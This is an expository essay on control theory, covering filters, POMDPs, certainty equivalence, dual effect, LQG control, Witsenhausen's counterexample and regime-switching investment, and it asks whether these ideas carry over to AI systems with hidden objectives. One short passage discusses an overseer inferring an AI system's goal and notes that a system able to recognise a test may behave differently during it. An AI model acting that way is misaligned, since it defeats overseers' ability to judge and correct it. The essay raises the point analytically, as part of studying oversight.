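# Estimating a Hidden Regime and Acting on the Estimate: Does the Separation of Estimation and Control Extend to AI Systems with Unobserved Objectives?

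## Hidden states, filters and what separation means

The separation of estimation and control is a principle of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. It applies to systems whose condition the controller cannot see and has to infer from noisy measurements. Where the principle holds, the controller can first estimate the hidden condition and then choose an action from the estimate alone. Engineers used the principle early, and Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, listed paper machines, a pilot distillation plant and supertanker autopilots among the applications of linear stochastic control, where the principle takes its simplest form. Financial mathematicians use the same idea for an investor who cannot tell whether the market is in a good or a bad spell.

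In AI, an objective can also be hidden. An AI system may have to act for a user whose wishes nobody has stated, and the people responsible for a system may be unable to tell what goal its behaviour serves. One could estimate the objective like any other hidden quantity and then act on the estimate. Whether that works depends partly on which separation principle is meant, because control theorists have used the word "separation" for properties of very different strength.

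### Estimating a regime from price moves

An investor watches a market that can be in one of two regimes, good or bad. A regime is a hidden condition that sets the parameters of what the investor observes. In each period the price moves up or down, and an up move has probability 0.6 in the good regime and 0.4 in the bad one. These numbers are the observation model, the assumed probability of each observation under each value of the hidden state. The investor starts with no information about which regime prevails and gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

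Now the price moves up. Bayes' rule multiplies each regime's prior probability by the probability of an up move in that regime, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(good | up) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

A second up move raises the probability to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. If the second move is down instead, the probability returns to 0.5.

So far the regime has stayed fixed, but in a hidden Markov model it can change. The hidden state follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the regime flips with probability 0.1 between periods. An investor who puts 0.6 on the good regime after the first up move must adjust that figure for a possible flip, to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, before applying Bayes' rule to the next price move. A second up move then gives about 0.67 instead of 0.69, because the regime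 may have changed since the first move.

A filter is a rule that revises the probabilities of a hidden state as each observation arrives, by predicting and then updating. Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, write down the same recursion for a trading signal that drifts back towards one of several hidden levels. The Kalman filter is the version for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and the Wonham filter is a continuous-time version for a hidden Markov chain. Each of these filters produces a belief state, which is the current probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything observed so far. With two regimes, the belief state is a single number.

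### Acting on a belief

A filter only estimates the hidden state. Adding actions and rewards turns the hidden Markov model into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) borrowed the image of a frog jumping between lily pads to describe an ordinary Markov decision process. In a POMDP, the frog is in fog and unsure which pad it is on.

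Formally, the hidden state moves from k to i with probability p(i | k, a) when the decision-maker takes action a. The decision-maker then sees observation j with probability q(j | i, a). An action taken in state i earns an expected reward r(i, a), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. If b(k) is the current probability of state k, the belief after action a and observation j is

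b′(i) = q(j | i, a) Σₖ p(i | k, a) b(k) / P(j | b, a)

where the denominator is the total probability of seeing j. Write T(b, a, j) for this new belief. The best achievable value V then satisfies the Bellman equation on the belief state:

V(b) = maxₐ { Σᵢ b(i) r(i, a) + β Σⱼ P(j | b, a) V(T(b, a, j)) }

The first sum is the immediate reward the decision-maker expects. The second averages, over the possible observations, the value of the belief that each would produce. This is the usual dynamic programming equation, with a belief in place of the visible state.

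The investor can discard the price history because every term on the right-hand side is a function of b and a. The belief determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next observation. The belief, the action and that observation together determine the next belief. Two investors with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same prospects under any plan, and remembering more of the history would not help either of them. In the fixed-regime market, "up" and "up, down, up" both lead to a belief of 0.6, so the investor has no reason to treat them differently.

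*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) states two of the conditions this argument requires. A single controller must have access to all past measurements and actions, and the noise in a new measurement may depend only on the most recent state, action and disturbance. If measurement errors persist for several periods, a belief about the current regime is not enough, and the modeller has to expand the hidden state to include whatever persists.

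As an example of the equation, suppose the regime is fixed and the investor can place at most one bet, which gains 1 in the good regime and loses 2 in the bad one. At belief b the expected gain is b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2, so the bet is worth taking only when b is above two thirds. After one up move b is 0.6, and betting immediately would lose 0.2 on average. Now suppose the investor can wait for one more price move at no cost. With probability 0.52 the price rises, b increases to 0.69, and the bet has an expected gain of about 0.077. With probability 0.48 the price falls and the investor does not bet. Waiting is therefore worth 0.52 × 0.077, or about 0.04.

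The value of deciding at once is zero for b up to two thirds and rises linearly after that. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal payoff is likewise a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and they built an algorithm on this result. The function has this shape because each complete plan has an expected payoff that is linear in the belief, and the optimum at each belief is the highest of these payoffs. Macrì and colleagues credit the framework, which is somewhat older, to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Monahan's history also credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model, Aoki with work similar to Åström's, and Striebel with proving for a wide class of problems that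 the belief is a sufficient summary.

### Three properties under one name

The weakest property called separation is the reduction to full information, which restates a problem with a hidden state as one in which the belief is a visible state variable. Kreidl uses "separation principle" in this sense. Even this property is useful, because the design of the filter does not depend on the rewards or on the rule for choosing actions. A cautious investor and a reckless one who see the same prices run the same filter. The rule for choosing actions does depend on the filter, however, because it has to allow for how the belief will move, as the value of waiting in the betting example shows.

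Certainty equivalence is a stronger property. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) restate its definition in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*. Solving the problem as though the state were visible and nothing disturbed it gives a rule φ that assigns an action to each state. Certainty equivalence holds if the best action in the real problem is φ applied to the conditional mean of the state. The action then doesn't depend on how uncertain the controller is. Any problem with this property also satisfies the reduction, since the mean is part of the belief, but the converse fails. In the betting example, the full-information rule is to bet in the good regime and decline in the bad one. An investor who gives the good regime a probability of 0.6 and acts as though it were certain will bet, and will lose 0.2 on average. Certainty equivalence does hold for linear systems with quadratic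 costs and Gaussian noise, which is the setting where most engineers first learn about it.

Derpich and Yüksel use "separation" for an intermediate property, in which the best action depends on the data only through the conditional mean, whether or not the rule is the one that would be optimal with full information. A POMDP can therefore have separation in Kreidl's sense but not in theirs.

The absence of a dual effect is a different sort of property, because it concerns the flow of information rather than the form of the best action. An action has a dual effect if, besides its direct consequences, it influences how much the controller will learn about the hidden state. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study nearly the simplest case. A controller chooses an input u and observes y = θu + noise,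 where θ is an unknown constant. If the current variance of θ is P and the noise has variance 1, the variance after the observation is P/(1 + Pu²). The controller learns nothing from an input of zero. Starting from P = 1, an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. Dual control is the study of how to trade such learning against immediate cost.

A small investor's actions cannot affect the investor's uncertainty about the hidden regime if prices are exogenous, meaning that those actions do not affect prices. Exogeneity is sufficient for this but not necessary. In the linear-Gaussian case, the controller's actions move the hidden state but do not affect the uncertainty about it.

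Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, argued that for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if there is no dual effect. The absence of a dual effect does imply certainty equivalence in that setting, but Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the converse and gave a counterexample. Their controller has no useful measurement at first and later learns only whether the state is positive or negative. An early push shifts the state and so changes how informative the later reading will be, which is a dual effect. Certainty equivalence still holds because the most informative push is zero, which is also what certainty equivalence prescribes. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, at a single step of the Bellman equation in their own model, acting on the estimate can be optimal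 even though the input changes the variance, provided the expected future cost does not vary with the input.

Outside the linear-quadratic setting, certainty equivalence can also fail when there is no dual effect. The bet above has no dual effect, since the price moves arrive whether or not the investor bets, but certainty equivalence fails because the losses in the bad regime are larger than the gains in the good one. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, name the two reasons a controller may depart from certainty equivalence. Caution is the response to uncertainty that the action cannot reduce, and probing is action taken partly to learn. Ruling out a dual effect removes the motive for probing but does not affect caution.

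### What the reduction takes for granted

Even the weakest property requires a lot of prior knowledge. Monahan points out that the decision-maker in a POMDP knows every element of the model and is ignorant only of the current state. The known elements include the prior, the switching probabilities, the observation model and the reward of each action in each hidden state. Macrì and colleagues say such knowledge is often unrealistic in practice, and they train neural networks to approximate the filter without it.

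Errors in the observation model can do serious damage. Suppose the investor reverses the two probabilities of an up move, using 0.4 for the good regime and 0.6 for the bad. If the regime is good and stays good, most moves will be up, and the investor will become increasingly certain that it is bad. Or suppose that up moves are equally likely in both regimes. Then the belief stays at the prior, and the regime is not identifiable from any number of observations of this kind. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the first failure, and the second is visible only to someone who examines the model.

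One can move an unknown parameter into the hidden state and estimate it along with the rest, as Åström did for linear systems with unknown coefficients. This requires a prior over the parameters and makes the belief much larger. With a three-dimensional hidden state, the belief is a probability distribution over three-dimensional space, and even storing a value for every such distribution is a major difficulty. Åström reported in 1975 that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem this way. Computers have improved since, but Wang and colleagues still find no closed-form solution in general for a problem with one unknown number.

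The assumption of known rewards gets less attention because it is nearly trivial in a market, where a gain counts as a gain in either regime. In a footnote, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) takes the reward function as given and adds that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right. When the hidden quantity is the objective, the reduction depends mainly on this assumption. It then requires a list of candidate objectives, a known reward for every action under each of them, and an observation model that links each candidate to some visible behaviour. A filter can only distribute probability among the candidates on the list, so an objective that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

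### Three ways an objective can go unobserved

The same three questions apply to every case that follows, from linear control to the auditing of language models. Is the belief enough to act on? Can the estimate be used as if it were the true value? Do actions change what the estimator will learn? When an objective is hidden, the answers depend heavily on who does not know it.

An assistant may not know what its user wants. It then has to infer the user's reward from instructions, corrections and choices while already acting on the user's behalf. This looks most like a POMDP of the situations with a hidden objective, because the same party estimates and acts. It also has an obvious dual effect, since the assistant can ask a question. However, the user also makes decisions, and may phrase a request differently because they know the assistant is trying to learn from it.

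During reinforcement learning, a training procedure scores a network's outputs and adjusts its parameters to raise the score. Once deployed, the network may receive no reward signal. If the right behaviour differs between tasks, its input is then the only evidence of which reward applies. Training may also have left the network with a latent objective, a goal that shapes its behaviour but is not directly visible to the network, its developers or both. Such a system has no separate filter to inspect, and whether its internal computations amount to a belief state is an empirical question.

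Lastly, an overseer, the person or system that must judge what an AI system is pursuing, may be unable to observe the system's goal directly. The overseer estimates the goal from the system's behaviour and then decides whether to deploy, restrict or retrain the system. A small investor's attempt to infer the regime does not move the market price, but an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, in which case the observations depend on the overseer's choices. To run a filter, the overseer therefore needs a model of how each candidate goal would affect behaviour both during tests and outside them.

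## A linear system with one controller, and with two

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the textbook setting for certainty equivalence. The state and the measurements depend linearly on earlier states and actions, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is a sum of squares. A problem with a single decision is enough to show most of the argument.

### One decision

A hidden quantity x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller reads y = x + v, where v is independent noise with the same distribution, and then chooses an action u to minimise the expected value of (x + u)² + u². The first square penalises whatever remains of x after the action, and the second penalises the size of the action.

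Completing the square rewrites the cost as

(x + u)² + u² = 2(u + x/2)² + x²/2

The last term doesn't involve u. A controller who could see x would therefore choose u = −x/2 and pay 1/2 on average.

When x is hidden, the controller first needs an estimate. Half of the variance of y comes from x and half from the noise, so the conditional mean of x is x̂ = y/2. The error e = x − x̂ has variance 1/2. It is also uncorrelated with every function of y, and the action is such a function, because the controller has nothing else to go on. The cross term between e and the rest therefore averages to zero, and the expected cost is

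1/2 + 1/4 + 2E[(u + x̂/2)²]

Here 1/2 is the minimum with full information, and not seeing x adds 1/4. The controller can influence only the remaining term, and the action u = −x̂/2 = −y/4 makes it zero. This is the full-information rule with the estimate x̂ in place of x. The total is 0.75, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

### Many decisions and the Kalman filter

With several periods, the state moves and the controller takes a new reading each time. In the scalar case,

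xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + wₜ and yₜ = c xₜ + vₜ

where wₜ and vₜ are independent Gaussian noises with variances W and V. The controller pays q xₜ² + r uₜ² in each period and a multiple of the squared state at the end.

The Kalman filter keeps two numbers, the current estimate mₜ and its error variance Pₜ. After an action uₜ, it predicts the next state as a mₜ + b uₜ, with error variance M = a²Pₜ + W. When the next reading arrives, the filter moves the prediction by h times the surprise, which is the reading minus c times the prediction. The gain h is cM/(c²M + V), and the error variance falls to (1 − hc)M.

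Suppose that a, b, c and V all equal 1 and W is 1/2. A first reading of 2 gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1/2, as in the one-decision problem. If the controller then acts with u = −0.5, the filter predicts a next state of 0.5 with variance 1. A second reading of 1.5 exceeds the prediction by 1. The gain is 1/2, so the new estimate is 1 and the variance is 1/2 again. A different action would have shifted the prediction by a known amount but would not have changed M, h or the variance, because neither u nor y appears in their formulas.

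The cost separates in the same way as before, one period at a time, starting from the last. Let sₜ be the weight on xₜ² in the cost still to come under full information. It satisfies a backward recursion called a Riccati equation:

sₜ = q + a²sₜ₊₁ − (a b sₜ₊₁)² / (r + b²sₜ₊₁)

The full-information rule is uₜ = −gₜxₜ, with gₜ = a b sₜ₊₁ / (r + b²sₜ₊₁). Completing the square in every period turns the total expected cost into a constant plus the sum over t of

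(r + b²sₜ₊₁) { E[(uₜ + gₜmₜ)²] + gₜ²Pₜ }

The first term in the braces is the control part, which the controller reduces to zero by choosing uₜ = −gₜmₜ. The second is the estimation-error part. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) gives the same decomposition for vectors in continuous time.

In LQG control, the filter and the controller can therefore be designed separately. The filter doesn't depend on the costs, and computing gₜ doesn't require knowing how noisy the sensors are, because neither V nor W appears in the Riccati equation for sₜ.

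### The step that early proofs skipped

This argument works only if Pₜ does not depend on how the controller acts. If some actions could make later estimates more accurate, the controller might do better by accepting a larger control part in exchange for a smaller error part. That would be a dual effect, and setting uₜ = −gₜmₜ would no longer be clearly right. Georgiou and Lindquist say that a common mistake in the early literature was to assume, without checking, that the error covariance (the version of Pₜ for a vector state) does not depend on the control.

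The mistake is easy to make because the effect of the actions cancels out of the estimation error. In a linear system, the state is the sum of what it would have been with no control and the accumulated effect of the actions. The controller knows its own actions, so their effect is the same in the state and the estimate, and subtracting one from the other leaves only the error in estimating the uncontrolled state. But that estimate still uses readings of the controlled system, and if the control rule is nonlinear, the actions and readings are no longer Gaussian. One then can't assume that the Kalman filter gives the conditional mean, or that no nonlinear rule could extract extra information from the data.

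The gap closes if the controlled and uncontrolled readings carry the same information, meaning that anyone who has one record and knows the control rule can reconstruct the other. In discrete time this follows by induction. The first reading comes before any action, so it is the same in both records. The first action is a function of that reading, so its effect on the second reading is known and the controller can subtract it. In the example above, a reading of 1.5 after an action of −0.5 corresponds to an uncontrolled reading of 2. The same step applies in each later period, and adding the effects back recovers the controlled record. The uncontrolled readings are Gaussian under any control rule, and no rule can add to the information in them.

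In continuous time there is no gap between reading and acting, so the induction cannot start. The action at each moment depends on readings that depend on the actions up to that moment. Georgiou and Lindquist note that a small delay in processing the data restores the argument, because the controlled and uncontrolled records can then be matched one short interval at a time. They also object to textbooks that derive the continuous-time result as a limit of the discrete one. The limiting equation for the error covariance holds only if the two records carry the same information, which is what the proof has to establish.

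Feedback loops can go wrong in surprising ways when the equations alone define them. Georgiou and Lindquist give the example of a component that outputs its input plus a copy delayed by a time d. If an external signal z₀ enters a loop around this component, the signal z in the loop must satisfy

z(t) = z₀(t) + z(t) + z(t − d)

The two copies of z(t) cancel, leaving z(t) = −z₀(t + d). The component responds only to the present and the past, but the loop would reproduce the external signal before it arrived. A proof of separation has to exclude control rules that create such loops.

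### From Wonham's theorem to noise with jumps

In 1968 W. Murray Wonham proved a separation theorem for control rules that are Lipschitz functions of the estimate, meaning that the action changes at most in proportion to a change in the estimate. His theorem covered costs more general than sums of squares. With such costs, the best rule may differ from the full-information one, so the theorem gives the intermediate property in Derpich and Yüksel's classification, where the action depends on the data only through the conditional mean.

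Wonham's proof assumed, among many other technical conditions, that the matrix linking the state to the measurements is square, with a determinant bounded away from zero. The proof therefore requires as many independent measurements as state variables, so it does not cover a controller that infers both the position and the speed of a vehicle from readings of its position. Georgiou and Lindquist call this a serious restriction. They credit Fleming and Rishel with a much simpler later proof for quadratic costs, which allowed control rules that were Lipschitz functions of the whole record of readings. They also note that a popular textbook by Kwakernaak and Sivan proved the principle only for linear rules but claimed that it held without qualification.

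Georgiou and Lindquist's own condition is that, for every possible path of the noise, the feedback loop's equations have exactly one solution, which depends only on the past. They call a control rule that meets this condition deterministically well-posed, and prove that under such a rule the controlled and uncontrolled readings carry the same information. The linear rule based on the Kalman estimate is therefore the best of all well-posed rules, including nonlinear and discontinuous ones.

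Their condition excludes some rules that probability theorists would accept. One example is a controller that pushes a state x, when it is near zero, with strength |x|^(2/3). With ordinary random noise, the equation has a unique solution with probability one. But on the single path where the noise is exactly zero, the equation allows the state to stay at zero forever or leave it at any moment. Georgiou and Lindquist regard such a rule as physically questionable. They concede that well-posedness is often hard to verify.

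In return, their theorem extends beyond Gaussian noise to any martingale, a process whose expected future change is always zero given its past, including one with jumps. The control rule has the same gains as before but uses the conditional mean instead of the Kalman estimate. The completion of squares makes this plausible, because it uses only the variances of the noise and its lack of predictable drift. The Gaussian assumption is needed only to compute the estimate.

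In the one-decision problem, let x now be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which leaves its mean and variance unchanged, and keep the Gaussian noise v. Bayes' rule now gives the conditional mean tanh(y) instead of y/2, and the best action u is still minus half the estimate. After a reading of y = 4, x is almost certainly +1, so the best action is about −0.5. The linear rule would give −1, twice as large as the best action would be if x were known.

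Georgiou and Lindquist analyze a dynamic version that resembles a change of regime. A state starts at zero and jumps by +1 or −1 at an unknown time. The controller observes the state only through white noise and tries to keep it near zero with small actions. The candidate rule multiplies the conditional mean of the state by a gain that depends only on the cost weights and the time remaining, but computing that mean requires a nonlinear filter with three coupled equations. Georgiou and Lindquist could not prove that the resulting loop is well-posed, so even here the rule is known to be optimal only if well-posedness is assumed.

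### Two controllers with one goal

In the same year as Wonham's theorem, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with the same linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, but with control divided between two controllers. Witsenhausen's counterexample shows that linear rules need not be optimal in such cases, although many researchers had expected them to be.

The initial state x₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, producing x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only y = x₁ + n, where the noise n has variance 1, and subtracts u₂. The two share a single objective, to minimise

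J = k² E[u₁²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²]

The first controller's cost is k² times the square of the distance it moves the state. The second controller can move the state at no cost, but its cost depends on whatever is left. Every equation in the problem is linear, although *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as having a single nonlinearity.

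If the second controller also knew x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. The problem is difficult because the second controller observes neither u₁ nor the x₀ on which u₁ was based, so it can't subtract the effect of u₁ from its reading, as a single controller with a memory would. The argument that controlled and uncontrolled readings carry the same information therefore doesn't hold.

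Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Moving the state is cheap here, since k² is 0.04, and the initial state varies much more than the noise. Consider first a linear rule x₁ = αx₀. The second controller's best response is the conditional mean of x₁, and the expected cost is

J(α) = (1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²)

Two values of α give the minimum of 0.96. When α is about 0.958, the first controller barely changes the state, and the second must estimate a large quantity from a noisy observation. When α is about 0.042, the first controller cancels nearly all of the state and incurs a penalty for the control it uses.

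Witsenhausen's alternative sends every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative x₀ to −5. The average of |x₀| is 5√(2/π), or about 3.99, so the first controller's expected cost is 0.04 × (25 + 25 − 10 × 3.99), which is about 0.404. The second controller only has to decide whether a reading with noise of standard deviation 1 came from +5 or −5. It is almost never wrong, so its expected cost is about 0.00002. The total is about 0.40, less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

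The first controller moves a state of 1, which is already close to zero, out to 5. This takes the state further from the goal of zero, but it makes the state easy for the second controller to identify, and the second controller can remove any state it can identify. Control theorists call this signalling. In the terms of section one, u₁ has a dual effect, although the controller that learns from the action is not the one that takes it.

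The second controller's filter therefore depends on the first controller's rule. If the reading is 3 and the first controller uses the linear rule with α = 0.958, the best estimate of x₁ is about 2.87. With α = 0.042 it is about 0.13, and with the two-level rule it is almost exactly 5. Nobody can design the second controller's filter before choosing the first controller's rule, so even the weaker kind of independence, in which the design of the filter ignores the control rule, does not hold.

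The controllers also cannot find the better arrangement by improving their rules one at a time. If the first controller's rule is linear, x₁ is Gaussian and the second controller's best response is linear. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller faces a quadratic cost and its best response is also linear. At either of the two linear solutions, neither controller gains by changing its rule alone, so they have to adopt the two-level code together. Any two parties with a common goal and separate information, such as an assistant and its user, could face the same difficulty.

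### The search for the best pair of rules

The benchmark needs more than two levels. Adding levels lets the first controller move the state a shorter distance, as long as neighbouring levels stay far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish them. In *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) list the main earlier improvements and add their own. They count steps on the positive side only, and count a step that straddles zero as a half step.

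| First controller's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| 1 flat step (Witsenhausen) | 0.404253 |
| 2 flat steps | 0.190 |
| 2.5 sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| 3.5 sloped steps | 0.1670790 |
| 4 sloped steps | 0.16692319 |
| 5 sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

A slight slope helps because it lets the first controller leave each state a little closer to where it started. In the four-step rule, starting states between about 14 and 20 end up in a narrow band near 16.8. Mehmetoglu and colleagues found these rules by assigning starting states to steps at random and gradually reducing the randomness, which made new steps appear. The fifth step lowers the cost by less than a millionth because it applies to starting states that almost never occur.

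The lowest published figure is about 0.1669. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reported 0.166897 and described the result as very close to that of the best known controller, which Tseng and Tang had found in 2017. Tseng's method does not assume how many steps the control rule has. It adjusts the action separately at thousands of sample points, alternating small local corrections with a search that copies actions from neighbouring points. The copying lets the rule jump from one level to another.

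Nobody has found the exact optimum for these parameters, but there was a major advance in October 2026. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved precisely when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, let q be the solution between 0 and 1 of

σ² q (2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

Linear rules are then optimal exactly when k is at least (2 − q)√(1 − q²). For σ = 5 this threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark value of k = 0.2. A large k favours linear rules because it penalizes signalling heavily. Above the threshold, the optimal pair is unique, and a single equation gives its gain.

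Below the threshold, Lu and Li proved that no optimal rule for the first controller is "tame". Tame functions include polynomials, exponentials and anything assembled from finitely many such pieces. They can't oscillate forever, but in an optimal rule the ratio x₁/x₀ keeps oscillating between a lower and an upper value as x₀ grows. So no rule with a finite number of straight steps is exactly optimal, even if it scores well in the table. The theorem doesn't quantify how far such a rule falls short of the optimum, and the gap may be tiny.

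Numerical searches alone could not have located this boundary. Lu and Li tried 192 combinations of k and σ and found a nonlinear rule that beat the best linear one in 39 cases, all below the threshold. At another 67 points below the threshold, their search found no improvement, although the theorem guarantees that one exists. They suggest that the gains their search missed may occur only from very rare starting states. They also conjecture that the complexity of the optimal rules will make it hard to construct one exactly or to prove a matching lower bound on the cost. Grover, Park and Sahai had already established the optimal cost to within a constant factor.

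### When linear rules survive

The loss from using only linear rules can be much larger than in the benchmark. Lu and Li cite a result of Mitter and Sahai that, for suitable sequences of parameters, strategies that use discrete levels beat the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor. But Ho and Chu proved that linear rules are optimal in LQG problems, even with several controllers, if information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one controller's action affects what another sees, the second also knows everything the first knew. A single controller with perfect memory satisfies this condition because it never loses information it had earlier.

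Whether linear rules are optimal also depends on the form of the cost. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (1987), Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-stage problems in which the second controller lacks the first one's information, as in Witsenhausen's case. They proved that the best rules are linear whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² produces the term −2u₁u₂. If the second controller instead had to estimate the original state, the cost would be k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)². This cost contains no such product, so linear rules are optimal again, although the second controller has no more information than before. Moving the state to a convenient level no longer makes the target easier to hit, because the target is now x₀.

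Linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs are therefore not enough to guarantee certainty equivalence. Whether it holds also depends on what each party knows when it acts, and on whether one party's action can change what another needs to estimate.

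## A small investor facing a hidden bull or bear market

A small investor does not face Witsenhausen's difficulty, because there is only one decision-maker and the trades are too small to affect anything the investor sees. But the problem differs from the LQG setting in two ways. The hidden state jumps between two values, so it isn't Gaussian and the Kalman filter doesn't apply, though the filter is easy to replace. The investor also maximises the expected utility of wealth instead of minimising a sum of squares. This second difference matters more, because it determines whether the investor can treat an estimate of the market's prospects as if it were the truth.

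### What prices reveal

Over a short time dt, the stock's return is

dR = μ dt + σ dW

Here μ is the drift, or expected return per year, and σ is the volatility. W is a Brownian motion, so its change over dt is Gaussian with mean zero and variance dt. The drift is μ₁ in a bull market and μ₂ in a bear market. The market switches from bull to bear at rate q₁₂ and back at rate q₂₁, so the chance that a bull market ends in the next dt is q₁₂ dt. In the running example, μ₁ is 0.20, μ₂ is −0.10, σ is 0.2 and both switching rates are 1 a year, so a regime lasts a year on average. The investor knows these numbers and sees the price but not the regime.

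The volatility has to be the same in both regimes, or the regime would not be hidden. Over any period, the sum of squared returns approaches σ² times the length of the period as the intervals between prices shrink, whatever the drift. An investor who watched the price continuously could therefore calculate the volatility, and from it the regime. Lleo and Runggaldier (2023), in *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems*, point out that the filter degenerates when volatility depends on the regime. Real prices arrive at intervals, so in practice a change in volatility would be strong evidence about the regime but not proof.

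Recording prices more often doesn't improve an investor's estimate of a constant drift, which has a standard error of σ/√T after T years. With σ = 0.2, it takes 400 years to bring the error down to one percentage point. In *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*, Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023) write that it is almost impossible to estimate the drift precisely from past prices alone, and that drifts are unlikely to stay constant for that long. An investor in this market will therefore remain uncertain about the drift, so it matters how they act under that uncertainty.

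### The Wonham filter

Let p be the investor's probability that the market is in the bull regime. The expected drift is then

μ̂ = p μ₁ + (1 − p) μ₂

Suppose for a moment that the regime can't switch. A return dR is Gaussian with mean μ₁ dt or μ₂ dt and variance σ² dt, so its likelihood in regime i is proportional to

exp( μᵢ dR/σ² − μᵢ² dt/(2σ²) )

For small dt this is 1 + μᵢ dR/σ². The second-order term of the exponential contains (dR)², which equals σ² dt to this order, and it cancels the term in μᵢ² dt. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

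p (1 + μ₁ dR/σ²) / (1 + μ̂ dR/σ²)

Expanding the fraction and again replacing (dR)² by σ² dt, one finds that the probability changes by

p (μ₁ − μ̂)(dR − μ̂ dt)/σ²

Since μ₁ − μ̂ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂), only the effect of switching remains to be added. The result is the Wonham filter:

dp = [q₂₁(1 − p) − q₁₂ p] dt + ((μ₁ − μ₂)/σ) p(1 − p) dŴ

where dŴ = (dR − μ̂ dt)/σ

The bracket is the rate at which the investor's belief would change without looking at prices. Probability flows into the bull regime at rate q₂₁(1 − p) and out of it at rate q₁₂ p. In the example, these flows balance at p = 0.5, and without news the belief would move halfway to that value in about four months.

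The last term describes how the investor's belief responds to news. Ŵ is the innovations process, and its increments are returns minus what the investor expected, measured in units of volatility. They play the same role as the surprise in the Kalman filter. The ratio (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ, which is 1.5 here, is the gap between the regimes relative to the noise. If it were zero, returns would carry no information about the regime. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so an investor who is nearly certain hardly reacts. The gain therefore depends on the current belief, and so on the prices so far, whereas the gain in the Kalman filter follows a schedule that the data cannot change.

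Suppose the stock gains 2% on a day that starts with p = 0.6. The expected drift is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08 a year, or about 0.0003 for one of the year's 252 trading days. The actual return exceeds this by 0.0197, and dividing by σ gives dŴ = 0.098. The coefficient on dŴ is 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the gain raises p by 0.035. Switching lowers p by 0.2/252, or 0.0008, so the new belief is about 0.635. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole day at once, without the small-dt approximation, gives 0.634.

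A 2% gain is about one and a half times the standard deviation of a day's return, yet it raises the belief p by less than 0.04. With twice the volatility, the same gain would raise p by only about 0.009 before accounting for switching, because σ affects both the ratio and the units of the surprise.

### The hidden regime drops out of the problem

The innovations process has a property that makes the rest possible. Its expected change is always zero given the investor's information, because μ̂ is the conditional mean of the drift. Its squared changes add up to elapsed time, because the noise in returns has not changed. A continuous process with both features is a Brownian motion, so the investor can write the return as

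dR = μ̂ dt + σ dŴ

The return is the same as before on every path, but it is split differently. On the day of the 2% gain, someone who knew the market was in the bull regime would attribute 0.08% to drift and 1.92% to noise, while the investor attributes 0.03% to expected drift and 1.97% to surprise. Björk, Davis and Landén use this rewriting as the main step of their analysis in *Optimal Investment under Partial Information*, and they can then take much of what they need from the theory of investors who see the drift.

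Let X be the investor's wealth, r the interest rate and π the fraction of wealth in the stock. The fraction can exceed 1, which means borrowing to buy more stock, or be negative, which means selling short. Wealth follows

dX/X = [r + π(μ̂ − r)] dt + πσ dŴ

This equation and the filter describe everything that matters for the investor's future. The investor observes both wealth X and belief p, the coefficients are known functions of p, and the true regime appears in neither equation. The investor therefore has an ordinary control problem with two state variables, X and p.

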